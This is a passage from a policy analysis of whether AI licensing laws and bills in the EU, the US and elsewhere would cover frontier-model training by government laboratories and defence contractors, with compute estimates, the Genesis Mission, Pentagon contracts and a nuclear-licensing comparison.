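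It is harder to tell whether the bill covers the contractor. The contractor receives far more than $50 million from the government, though an accountant might treat much of that as reimbursement for running the laboratory. But the contractor may not meet the $1 billion spending test. The run in the test case would take about 83 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example, which would cost about $167 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The contractor would need six such runs in three years to reach $1 billion. Buying 40,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $1.2 billion, but at a federal laboratory the department would probably pay for them. The bill also counts spending by the contractor's affiliates, so a contractor whose parent company is a commercial AI developer could still meet the test.

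The bill would count the original developer's computation as well as the laboratory's further training, which makes it hard to stay under the 10^26 threshold by starting from someone else's weights. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years, and could raise them by regulation but not lower them.

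The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan dated 2 June, counted a body as a frontier developer only if it had earned more than $50 million in the previous year. An agency with no revenue would have had none of the duties that depended on that term. The July bill drops revenue from the basic definition, so an agency could at least be a small frontier developer, but it adds the link to commerce, which the draft's definition of a model lacked. Both versions contain the clause on lawful federal activity.

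### Federal bills with no clause on agencies

The other main federal proposals do not mention the government's own models, so their effect on those models depends on words such as "person", "entity" and "deploy". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers any "person" that designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a model above 10^26 operations "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but it does not define "person". Under the presumption applied in *Return Mail*, the bill would probably not cover the Department of Energy.

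In the test case, the contractor is a person and plainly produces the model, but nobody intends the model for commerce. If that is right, the contractor would not have to take part in the department's testing programme. If the laboratory later adapted the model for sale, the contractor would have to take part or face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The Senate bill would require the department to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape human control. The department would therefore plan for a government takeover of the most dangerous projects. The bill does not provide for anyone else to test a model after a takeover, so the department would be both its owner and its tester.

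The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) comes closest to covering the test case. Republican Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. It defines "person" as "an individual or entity" and does not require a link to commerce. The model only has to be "accessible to users in the United States", and the laboratory's own scientists are arguably such users.

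On that view, the contractor would have had to follow federal standards for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and for protecting the weights. These duties apply to anyone who trains a covered model, whether or not it is for release. The Commerce Department's power to review a model for up to 90 days and prohibit it applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Handing the weights to the military might therefore count as deployment if the contractor is the developer, whereas the weights never leave the developer's custody if the developer is the government.

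It is unclear whether "entity" would also bind the department. The word is broader than the Dictionary Act's list of private bodies, and an agency is an entity in everyday English. But S. 5616 uses a separate term, "Executive agency", for the bodies that would help Commerce carry out the law, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. A court could conclude that Congress meant agencies to run the system and "persons" to obey it. The bill's findings also describe the danger as misuse by terrorists and hostile states, not an accident in an American government laboratory.

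The bill would require anyone who owns a data centre able to perform 10^20 operations a second to report its location and owner, which could reveal large clusters. The 40,000 chips in the earlier example sustain 4 × 10^19 operations a second, but the bill counts theoretical maximum speed, which is usually well above what chips sustain in training, so the cluster would probably be near the threshold. If the federal government owned the cluster, the earlier question about "entity" would apply again.

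A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), would go further than any of these proposals. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligent systems, and advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had written its rules. Because these restrictions cover development, they would apply even to a laboratory that never sold or released its model. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, including before release.

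The summary does not mention models built by government agencies, and its penalties suggest that the sponsors had private developers in mind. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and organisations a "corporate death penalty", which a court could hardly impose on an agency such as the Department of Energy. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the senator as saying that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". But the summary's definition covers any system able to disempower humanity, whoever builds it, and the sponsors want international agreements to stop such systems everywhere. It would be odd to ask other governments to accept a ban that did not apply to one's own. If the sponsors do mean to cover agencies, they could make that clear with one sentence in the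 bill.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in September. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could check their potential for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills reports no rule for models that government agencies build themselves, and a review before release would not cover a model that is never released.

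Officials have already exempted federal agencies from restrictions on an AI model. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it exempted access to Mythos 5 for about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies, according to Mills. Fable 5 stayed restricted until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The exemption was narrow, granted case by case under existing law, and concerned the use of a finished model. But it shows how an administration can restrict a model for the public and still let its own agencies use it.

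Two further proposals are less settled. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in court, but they had published no text by the middle of the month (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which the Commerce Department could suspend a dangerous model only by persuading a federal judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own. Taken literally, that limit might make it harder for the Department of Energy to stop a contractor's training run in one of the department's own laboratories, unless the department kept its ordinary contract rights.

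All the bills from 2025 and 2026 will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could then add a clause on federal agencies. A few other bills deal directly with the Pentagon's own AI, mostly with how the Pentagon uses it.

### Why governments want exemptions, and the replies

The EU justifies its exclusion mainly by who has the power to make rules. Recital 24 of the AI Act cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The recital adds that public international law is the better framework for military AI, and that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules.

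Critics answer that the treaty does not let a government escape European law merely by citing national security. The EU's Court of Justice held the same in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies keep their customers' data. But the judgment is of limited help with government AI projects, because the Court distinguished between duties that a state places on private companies, which European law can govern, and work that a state's own services do directly, which national law governs. EU law might therefore reach a contractor but not a ministry's own laboratory.

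The treaty argument explains why the EU should not license a French defence laboratory, but the French parliament could still license one. Likewise, Congress could license the federal laboratories that California cannot regulate.

American lawyers who defend an exemption can point to the president's role as commander in chief. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the president's authority over classified information largely to that role. These lawyers can argue that a licensing office could interfere with military command by refusing to permit a weapons project. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. And if the licensing office belongs to the Commerce Department, the president oversees both the office and the military and can settle disputes between them. The objection is much stronger against an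 independent commission whose members the president cannot freely dismiss. An office the president controls is therefore constitutionally safer, but it is also less likely to refuse the president's own project.

Secrecy is the most practical reason for these exemptions. A licence application would describe the model's purpose, site and safeguards, and every additional reader could leak details that hostile states want. Yet governments already let outsiders into secret work when the stakes are high enough. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that an independent body must authorise bulk interception of communications at the outset, even though interception is among a state's most secret activities. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also provides, where feasible, for classified assessments by independent third parties. Secrecy is therefore a weak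 reason to have no reviewers, though it is a good reason to choose ones with security clearances.

Governments also argue that military work cannot wait. A 90-day review could matter if a rival state were close to the same capability. Emergency procedures address part of this concern. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can approve an urgent wiretap and apply to a court within seven days. This approach would work less well for a training run, because officials can switch off a wiretap if the court refuses, but a model may already be far more capable by the time a reviewer rejects the run.

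Supporters of licensing who mainly want safety tests could accept a faster track for the military as long as the tests took place, but those who want a slowdown could not, because they want the delay itself.

European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, and its allies objected to the AI Act for a different reason. The Act does not define "national security", so they feared that a government could use the label for surveillance that would otherwise be illegal, such as some uses of facial recognition in public places. Supporters of the exclusion can reply that the word "exclusively" prevents this, because the Act still covers a police system used only partly for intelligence. But each government decides whether its own systems meet this test, often in secret.

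These critics were concerned with people under surveillance, and their preferred remedies, such as a right to complain or a duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights, would not delay a training run. But their point about labels also applies to training, because a ministry could declare at the start that a general-purpose model was exclusively for defence, and no outsider could disprove it.

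### The test case under each text

The table shows how each text would apply to the contractor's training run at the national laboratory. For the foreign laws, the laboratory is assumed to do defence work and belong to a country the law covers.

| Text | Would it bind the training run? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No supply on a market; development before that point is also outside the Act |
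| Council of Europe convention | No | National defence is out of scope |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No, if a presidential decree covers the project | Use only for defence or national security |
| China's generative AI measures | No | No service to the public |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | States cannot regulate a federal laboratory without Congress's consent |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not | No use in commerce; the tests of revenue and spending |
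| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably not | The model is not for use in commerce |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Perhaps, for security and red-teaming standards; no review unless the model leaves the developer's custody | Whether laboratory staff are "users" and the contractor is the developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as its sponsors summarise it | Probably the contractor; unclear for the department | The meaning of "person or entity" |
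| American AI Security Act, as Mills describes it | No | The review comes before release, and no release is planned |

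## Who could build a frontier model under an exemption

Most of the texts in the table above would exempt the national laboratory's training run. How much that matters depends on how capable a model a government could build under the exemption. If exempt projects could produce only small or specialised systems, licensing private companies would still cover nearly all frontier models. If they could match the leading companies, the most capable models might come from projects that the licensing authority could not inspect.

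Building a frontier model requires chips, people who know how to train a model on tens of thousands of them at once, money, and either an existing model to start from or the unpublished methods behind one. Congress can supply the money, but private companies hold most of the rest. An agency working alone would therefore probably fall well short of the frontier, while a contractor may already have reached it. A state-directed project could combine several such companies, but no American project of this kind is publicly known to be building a frontier model.

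### A national laboratory working alone

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Companies have since overtaken the government by a wide margin. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of about 500 systems worldwide. Companies owned less than 40% of the dataset's computing performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership. The best company machines became 2.7 times faster each year, compared with 1.9 times for the best public ones.

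These shares are rough, because the dataset captures only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If anything, they probably overstate governments' share, because governments announce their machines more readily than companies do. Governments don't announce classified clusters, but one of frontier size would be hard to hide. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of capacity. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. An intelligence agency could plausibly conceal a cluster a tenth the size of the Indiana site.

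Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

To compare machines built from different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak speed. Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan, the largest known public machine in March 2025, at 22% of the speed of Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. That makes El Capitan equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. The table's figure for Lux is based on the 8-bit training speed that Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports, and the figure for Solstice assumes that each of its chips equals 2.5 H100s.

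| System | Who uses it | Size in H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | About 44,000 | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge and the chip maker AMD | About 10,000 | Running since November 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne National Laboratory, with Nvidia and Oracle | Perhaps 250,000 | Planned |
| Colossus 2 | xAI, with part rented to Anthropic | 1.4 million expected in 2026 | Running |
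| OpenAI's rented data centres, combined | OpenAI | About 1.7 million at the end of 2025 | Running |

El Capitan could still cross a licensing threshold. Pilz and colleagues assume that chips reach about 40% of their peak speed in training. At that rate, El Capitan would perform 10^26 operations in 66 days and finish the test-case run in about six and a half months. Lawrence Livermore would have to stop all other work on the machine during the run, including the nuclear weapons simulations that were the government's main reason for buying it.

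Public machines are far from matching the frontier. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends held. If such a run took a hundred days, El Capitan would need more than fifteen years to do the same work, and Solstice would need nearly three. The gap is likely to grow. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Pilz and colleagues found that the capacity of public machines doubled about every thirteen months.

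### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a national-scale government AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The mission connects the department's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies. Its first year produced a portfolio of 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

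"Super Intelligence" in that title is the administration's new official name for AI in general, and doesn't mean the department is building a system smarter than people. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop in February that coverage focused too much on the AI and that the mission used "AI for something — for science, for engineering" (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). The mission's projects include fusion, materials and biology. Most of this work needs specialised models, or a company's general-purpose model connected to laboratory equipment.

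The models now on the laboratories' machines fit this description. In May 2026 Argonne, near Chicago, opened a service that lets researchers at eight other national laboratories run AI models on its computers. The general-purpose ones are mostly models whose weights a company has published, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, alongside Argonne's own AuroraGPT, according to MeriTalk's *DOE's Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers*. The part of the mission assigned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, deserves more suspicion. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency is to work on classified AI development and "advanced model capabilities". Outsiders cannot tell how large that work is, but the machines it would run on limit its size.

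New machines are coming slowly. Lux opened in November 2026 with a little over 4,000 chips, and the larger Discovery is due in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). In October 2025 the department announced that Argonne would host Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips. A June 2026 copy of Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described Solstice and a smaller companion, Equinox, as in planning.

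In July Argonne asked industry how to build, operate and finance a centre the same size as Solstice. It expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private investment within 18 months and wants to avoid using much taxpayer money, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Relying on private investors is more a political choice than a financial necessity, because the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. But a laboratory that has to ask investors for $6 billion is in a weak position to compete with OpenAI, whose president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

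Finding qualified staff may be an even harder problem. Genesis draws on about 40,000 Energy Department scientists, engineers and technical workers, as well as private specialists, but very few of them are likely to have trained a frontier model. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year. The contractors that run the laboratories can pay more, but hardly enough to match the packages that Meta offered leading researchers in 2025.

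A laboratory could avoid part of this by starting from somebody else's model. Published weights are free, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the better open models as not far behind the leading ones in quality. Further training on El Capitan or Lux could make such a model very good at a particular military task. Matching the best general-purpose models would still take much more computation or the weights of a leading company's newest model, and a laboratory that got those weights from the company would no longer be working alone.

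The partnerships also create a legal problem, because a company that trained a commercial model at a federal site could argue that it was taking part in a federal project. The argument would be weak for an ordinary data centre on leased land, but stronger for a machine that the department helped to plan and uses every day. Lux is in a federal laboratory and AMD gets about half the time on it, so it more or less matches the hard case imagined earlier, a national laboratory cluster that does half its work for a company. Argonne is inviting organisations to co-fund or reserve capacity at its planned centre. In 2025 the department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Paducah, where the operator of the uranium plant once refused to apply for Kentucky's air pollution permit.

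### Contractors and the Pentagon's agreements

The American government already buys access to frontier models instead of building its own. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon wanted prototypes, particularly of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

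In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), to put their AI products on its classified networks. Some of the eight develop frontier models, while others mainly sell chips or cloud computing. As the department described them, the agreements covered existing products and did not commission a new frontier model.

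A $200 million contract would be about enough to pay for the test case's training run, at the rental price of $167 million estimated earlier, but it is only 0.4% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. The Pentagon is therefore an important customer but a minor source of funds for frontier development, and the companies would continue that work without it.

The frontier laboratories also hold a large share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20 to 30% of the capacity then operating in the world, according to a study by Epoch AI, which calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. Including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was still probably under half, because cloud customers and services such as advertising use much of the rest. An agency can rent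 some of this capacity. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on computing for federal customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts to its data centres for government work, including classified work. This would be more power than the largest single AI data centre has today, though spread over several sites. Renting it would give an agency the chips it needs, but not the people and methods.

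### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon's reliance on a supplier's model led to a dispute over how it could use that model. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human decision. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts should allow any lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits.

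Officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary tamper with a system. They also threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic held out, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, while Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for the classified networks. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation under another statute.

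The six-month period is good evidence that the government could not easily build a substitute. The Pentagon could have switched to a national laboratory's model if one of similar quality had existed, but it turned to Anthropic's competitors instead. In June, after restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5, the Commerce Department still let a group of federal agencies and companies keep using it.

The dispute shows that a contractor can attach conditions to its model even for military customers. A company that has promised a licensing authority to follow certain safeguards might insist on them in classified work too. But the dispute also shows that the government can apply a lot of pressure and that another company may be ready to take the work, so a condition that depends on one contractor's willingness to refuse business is a weak rule.

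The threat to use the Defense Production Act matters for other contractors too. The act allows the government to put its own orders ahead of a company's other work, and lawyers disagree about whether the government could also use it to force a company to retrain a model or remove safeguards. If so, a contractor might become part of a state-directed project without agreeing to it.

### How one model serves two customers

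A developer trains a large model in stages. Pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous general collection of text and code, has traditionally been the longest stage and usually the most expensive. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. The result is a set of weights, which the developer can copy at almost no cost. One copy can run in a commercial data centre for banks and students, and another on a classified network for intelligence analysts.

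The military version may need some further training, but much less than the original model did. In June 2025 Anthropic released versions of Claude for national security customers that, by its own account, refused less often when working with classified material. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes the same practice more widely, with commercial laboratories and militaries working together to adapt general models using military data. The paper points out that a compute threshold can miss this work. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but almost no model had passed that level at the time, so military use of commercial models fell outside the requirement.

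That gap has narrowed because the largest training runs have grown. It would widen again under a law that counted only the additional operations in a military adaptation. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by also counting the original developer's computation.

Shared weights also let a company claim the exemption for work it would have done anyway. Suppose a developer plans a new general-purpose model, and getting a licence to train it would take several months. Instead of applying, it signs a contract to supply the Pentagon with a "next-generation model for defence" and calls the training run defence work. It trains the model without a licence, delivers a copy, and later applies for permission to sell the same weights to the public. The authority can still refuse the sale, but the model has already been trained.

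A company could have a strong incentive to use defence work to avoid a licensing delay. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, or about $3.75 billion a month. If a delay to a new model cost a company of that size only a tenth of one month's revenue, the loss would be $375 million, nearly twice the ceiling of each 2025 defence contract. The company might rationally do the defence work at a loss to save time. The Pentagon would have little reason to object, because it would get the model sooner. Some reactor builders have similarly sought authorisation through the military instead of a civilian licence.

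How well the manoeuvre worked would depend on the exemption's wording. The European test of exclusive military purpose would make it risky, because a later commercial sale would show that the purpose was mixed, though the training would be over by then. A test of ministerial direction like Canada's would make it easy. The one-line federal law would rule it out for a company using its own data centre.

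Secrecy would also deter some companies, because classified work needs staff with security clearances. The government ordinarily gives clearances only to American citizens, and many leading researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. A company could try to classify only the work of adapting the model after training, but then it would have more trouble arguing that the whole training run was too secret for a licensing office to see.

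Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that military AI may need to be entirely separate from commercial models. They worry about personal data in the training material, errors in choosing targets, and adversaries attacking military systems through models that anyone can study. Their proposal would also prevent a company from passing off a commercial training run as defence work, because military and commercial models could no longer share weights. But a military that could not use commercial models would have to build its own or accept much weaker ones. Someone who supports licensing as a way to slow frontier AI development might therefore prefer that the Pentagon rent licensed models, even under troubling terms, rather than run an exempt training programme of its own.

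### Proposals for a government-led project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to study relations between the two countries. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, by which the commission meant systems at least as good as people at every intellectual task.

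The plan was less like the 1940s project than its name suggests. Companies would do the work with public money. The commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority for AI in the system that ranks defence orders, so that suppliers of materials would serve AI projects first. The commission said little about who would own the model or who would decide whether it was safe to continue.

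Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a fuller version in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to start some kind of project by 2027 or 2028, as officials realised what advanced AI meant for military power. Laboratories and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government, or work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so he did not think literal nationalisation was needed. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to supply trillions of dollars.

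Aschenbrenner thought that private companies could not protect their secrets from foreign spies, and that the head of a start-up should not make a decision with such consequences. He also argued that a safe lead over China would give the project time to solve safety problems before it went further. If he is right, a state-directed project could choose to slow down more easily than competing companies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang disagreed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), warning that an American Manhattan Project would invite rivals to race or to sabotage it. The disagreement is partly about whether a government that had gathered the best researchers and chips to win would then use its lead to pause for safety work, which an exemption would not require it to do.

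The most capable AI development could certainly happen by this route. A joint project of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have started 2026 with more than twice the computing capacity of OpenAI alone. It would have all three companies' researchers, methods and latest weights. The government would contribute security, legal powers and perhaps electricity, and it would not have to outspend the industry. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. The same share today would be roughly $130 billion, while Epoch AI expected AI investment to reach nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026.

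Congress has not created such a programme. The defence authorisation act for 2026 took the much smaller step of telling the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department study nationalisation as an option, but it has not become law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating committee, though its name sounds like the project Aschenbrenner described. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. He tasked it with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers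 and religious organisations, among others.

Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" has 120 days to report to him on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. Its charter also proposes that it examine whether laboratories should be legally required to report hacking and security breaches to the government (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). None of the reported tasks involves training a model, and the reports mention no budget for chips or research staff. Eastern Eye reports that the administration is not presenting the force as a regulator. The White House has released few details, so this account relies on Trump's announcement and press reports of the charter.

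The force's membership matters for exemptions because officials who want military access to advanced models would help write any standards it recommends for them. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic during the dispute over terms of use. The force could also recommend a government-led project, but nothing published by early December shows that it will.

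### State direction in China

The public record shows that China's government steers the country's AI industry quite heavily, mainly through money, chips and regulation, but does not show a single state-run frontier project. American advocates of a government project often assume that China has one.

In a 2017 plan, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the government named companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to lead particular fields. In early 2025 the government set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Several cities' funds invested in Zhipu, a leading model developer, that year. The state also backs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains and releases its own general-purpose models. State money therefore supports frontier-type work, but investment doesn't prove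 that officials choose what the developers train.

The evidence of state direction is stronger for chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, a developer owned by a hedge fund, to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's for training after technical failures. If the report is accurate, officials influenced the company's choice of equipment but let it reverse that choice. In December 2025, Reuters described an effort closer to a Manhattan Project, a secret program in Shenzhen to build the machines that make the most advanced chips, with Huawei coordinating companies and state research institutes. China needs these machines before any developer there can match American computing capacity.

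In the 2025 dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance and China about 15%, though China's share fluctuated so much in earlier years that the researchers were unsure whether the changes were real. The Vanguard USA reports that a state supercomputing centre in Shenzhen houses LineShine, the top machine on the November 2026 Top500 list. But the list ranks machines by the high-precision calculation used in scientific simulation, so first place is weak evidence of how well a machine can train AI. The list also omits many of the largest company clusters.

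Many governments, like China's, spend on infrastructure before models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects around the world. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59% of these projects build infrastructure such as data centres, and 32% develop or adapt models. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training one at the frontier, and is probably the only option most governments can afford.

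## Nuclear weapons work outside civilian licensing

American nuclear law provides the longest record of a licensing rule that exempts the government's own projects. Since 1954, private companies have needed a federal licence to run a reactor, but the plants that made the country's nuclear weapons have operated without one. Seventy years is long enough to see how the exemption affected safety at those plants and how far Congress and the government got in correcting it.

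### How Congress split the technology

The first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, made nuclear energy a state monopoly, so there was no need for a system to license power companies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, owned the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and told the AEC to license them. The AEC continued to make nuclear weapons without needing a license.

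Section 91 of the 1954 Act, now in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, authorises the weapons work, but the agency may produce weapons only with the president's express consent and direction, obtained at least once a year. The president can also authorise the Defense Department to build its own weapons or reactors for military purposes, but the department may not produce fissile material except what those reactors make incidentally.

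Section 110, as worded in the U.S. Code, requires no licence to build or operate facilities "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". It also exempts the Defense Department's reactors, including when contractors use them.

Congress deliberately exempted the Commission. The Act defines "person" to include every government agency except the Commission, so other agencies need licences. The one-sentence AI law would also have to include government agencies explicitly to bind them. The Tennessee Valley Authority holds licences for its power reactors, for example, and veterans' hospitals need them for radioactive materials. In *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories* (2003), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the Energy Department as unusual because, with few exceptions,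 every other federal facility has to meet outside standards for nuclear safety.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, partly because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the weapons plants went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Section 202 of the Energy Reorganization Act gave the NRC authority over a short list of the weapons agency's facilities. The list now covers demonstration reactors that supply a utility's grid or are meant to prove a commercial design, certain storage facilities for high-level waste, and, since 1998, plants that turn plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors, but it does not cover weapons production.

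In 1980 Congress also barred the use of federal money for any purpose related to NRC licensing of the Energy Department's defence work. It had to make an exception in 1998 so that the NRC could license the plutonium fuel plant. The ban is still law, and Congress moved it to a new place in the code in December 2025 without weakening it (U.S. Code, *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities*, 2025).

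The regulation 10 CFR 50.11 exempts some contractors from licensing (eCFR, *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*, 2026). A prime contractor, one that deals directly with the department, needs no licence for work at a site that the government owns or controls, or for developing, making, testing or storing nuclear weapons and their parts. Other contractors and subcontractors are exempt only if the NRC finds that the law allows the exemption and that the contract gives adequate assurance against undue risk to the public.

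If Congress copied this regulation into an AI law, the contractor in the test case would need no licence, because it trains the model for the department, under a prime contract, at a government site. The one-sentence law leaves unclear whether it would need one. To be exempt under the copied rule, a contractor working in its own data centre would have to argue that its model was a weapon, or persuade the licensing authority that the contract made the work safe.

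The table compares a power company's position with that of a contractor at three weapons sites. Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina made plutonium. Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped it into pits, the cores of warheads.

| Stage | Private power company | Contractor at Hanford, Savannah River or Rocky Flats |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | Safety analysis, federal review, public hearing and construction permit | Approval from the agency that ordered the plant |
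| Before starting up | Operating licence for the plant and a personal licence for each reactor operator | Authorisation from the same agency |
| While running | Inspection by the NRC, which can impose fines or order a shutdown | Inspection by the same agency |
| Records | Mostly public | Mostly secret |

Campaigners sued over radioactive water from two Colorado plants, a power company's licensed reactor at Fort St. Vrain and the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant, which had no licence. In *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal water pollution law did not cover nuclear materials regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. This left the NRC in charge of the discharges at Fort St. Vrain and the agency that owned Rocky Flats in charge of those at its own plant.

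### What self-regulation produced

The agency was both the plutonium's customer and the inspector of the plants that made it. For most of the Cold War it wanted more plutonium, and outsiders could see little of how the contractors produced it. Hanford's plants released about 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, mostly in the 1940s. People living downwind learned of the releases in 1986, when the Energy Department published about 19,000 pages of old records. The site still has about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked.

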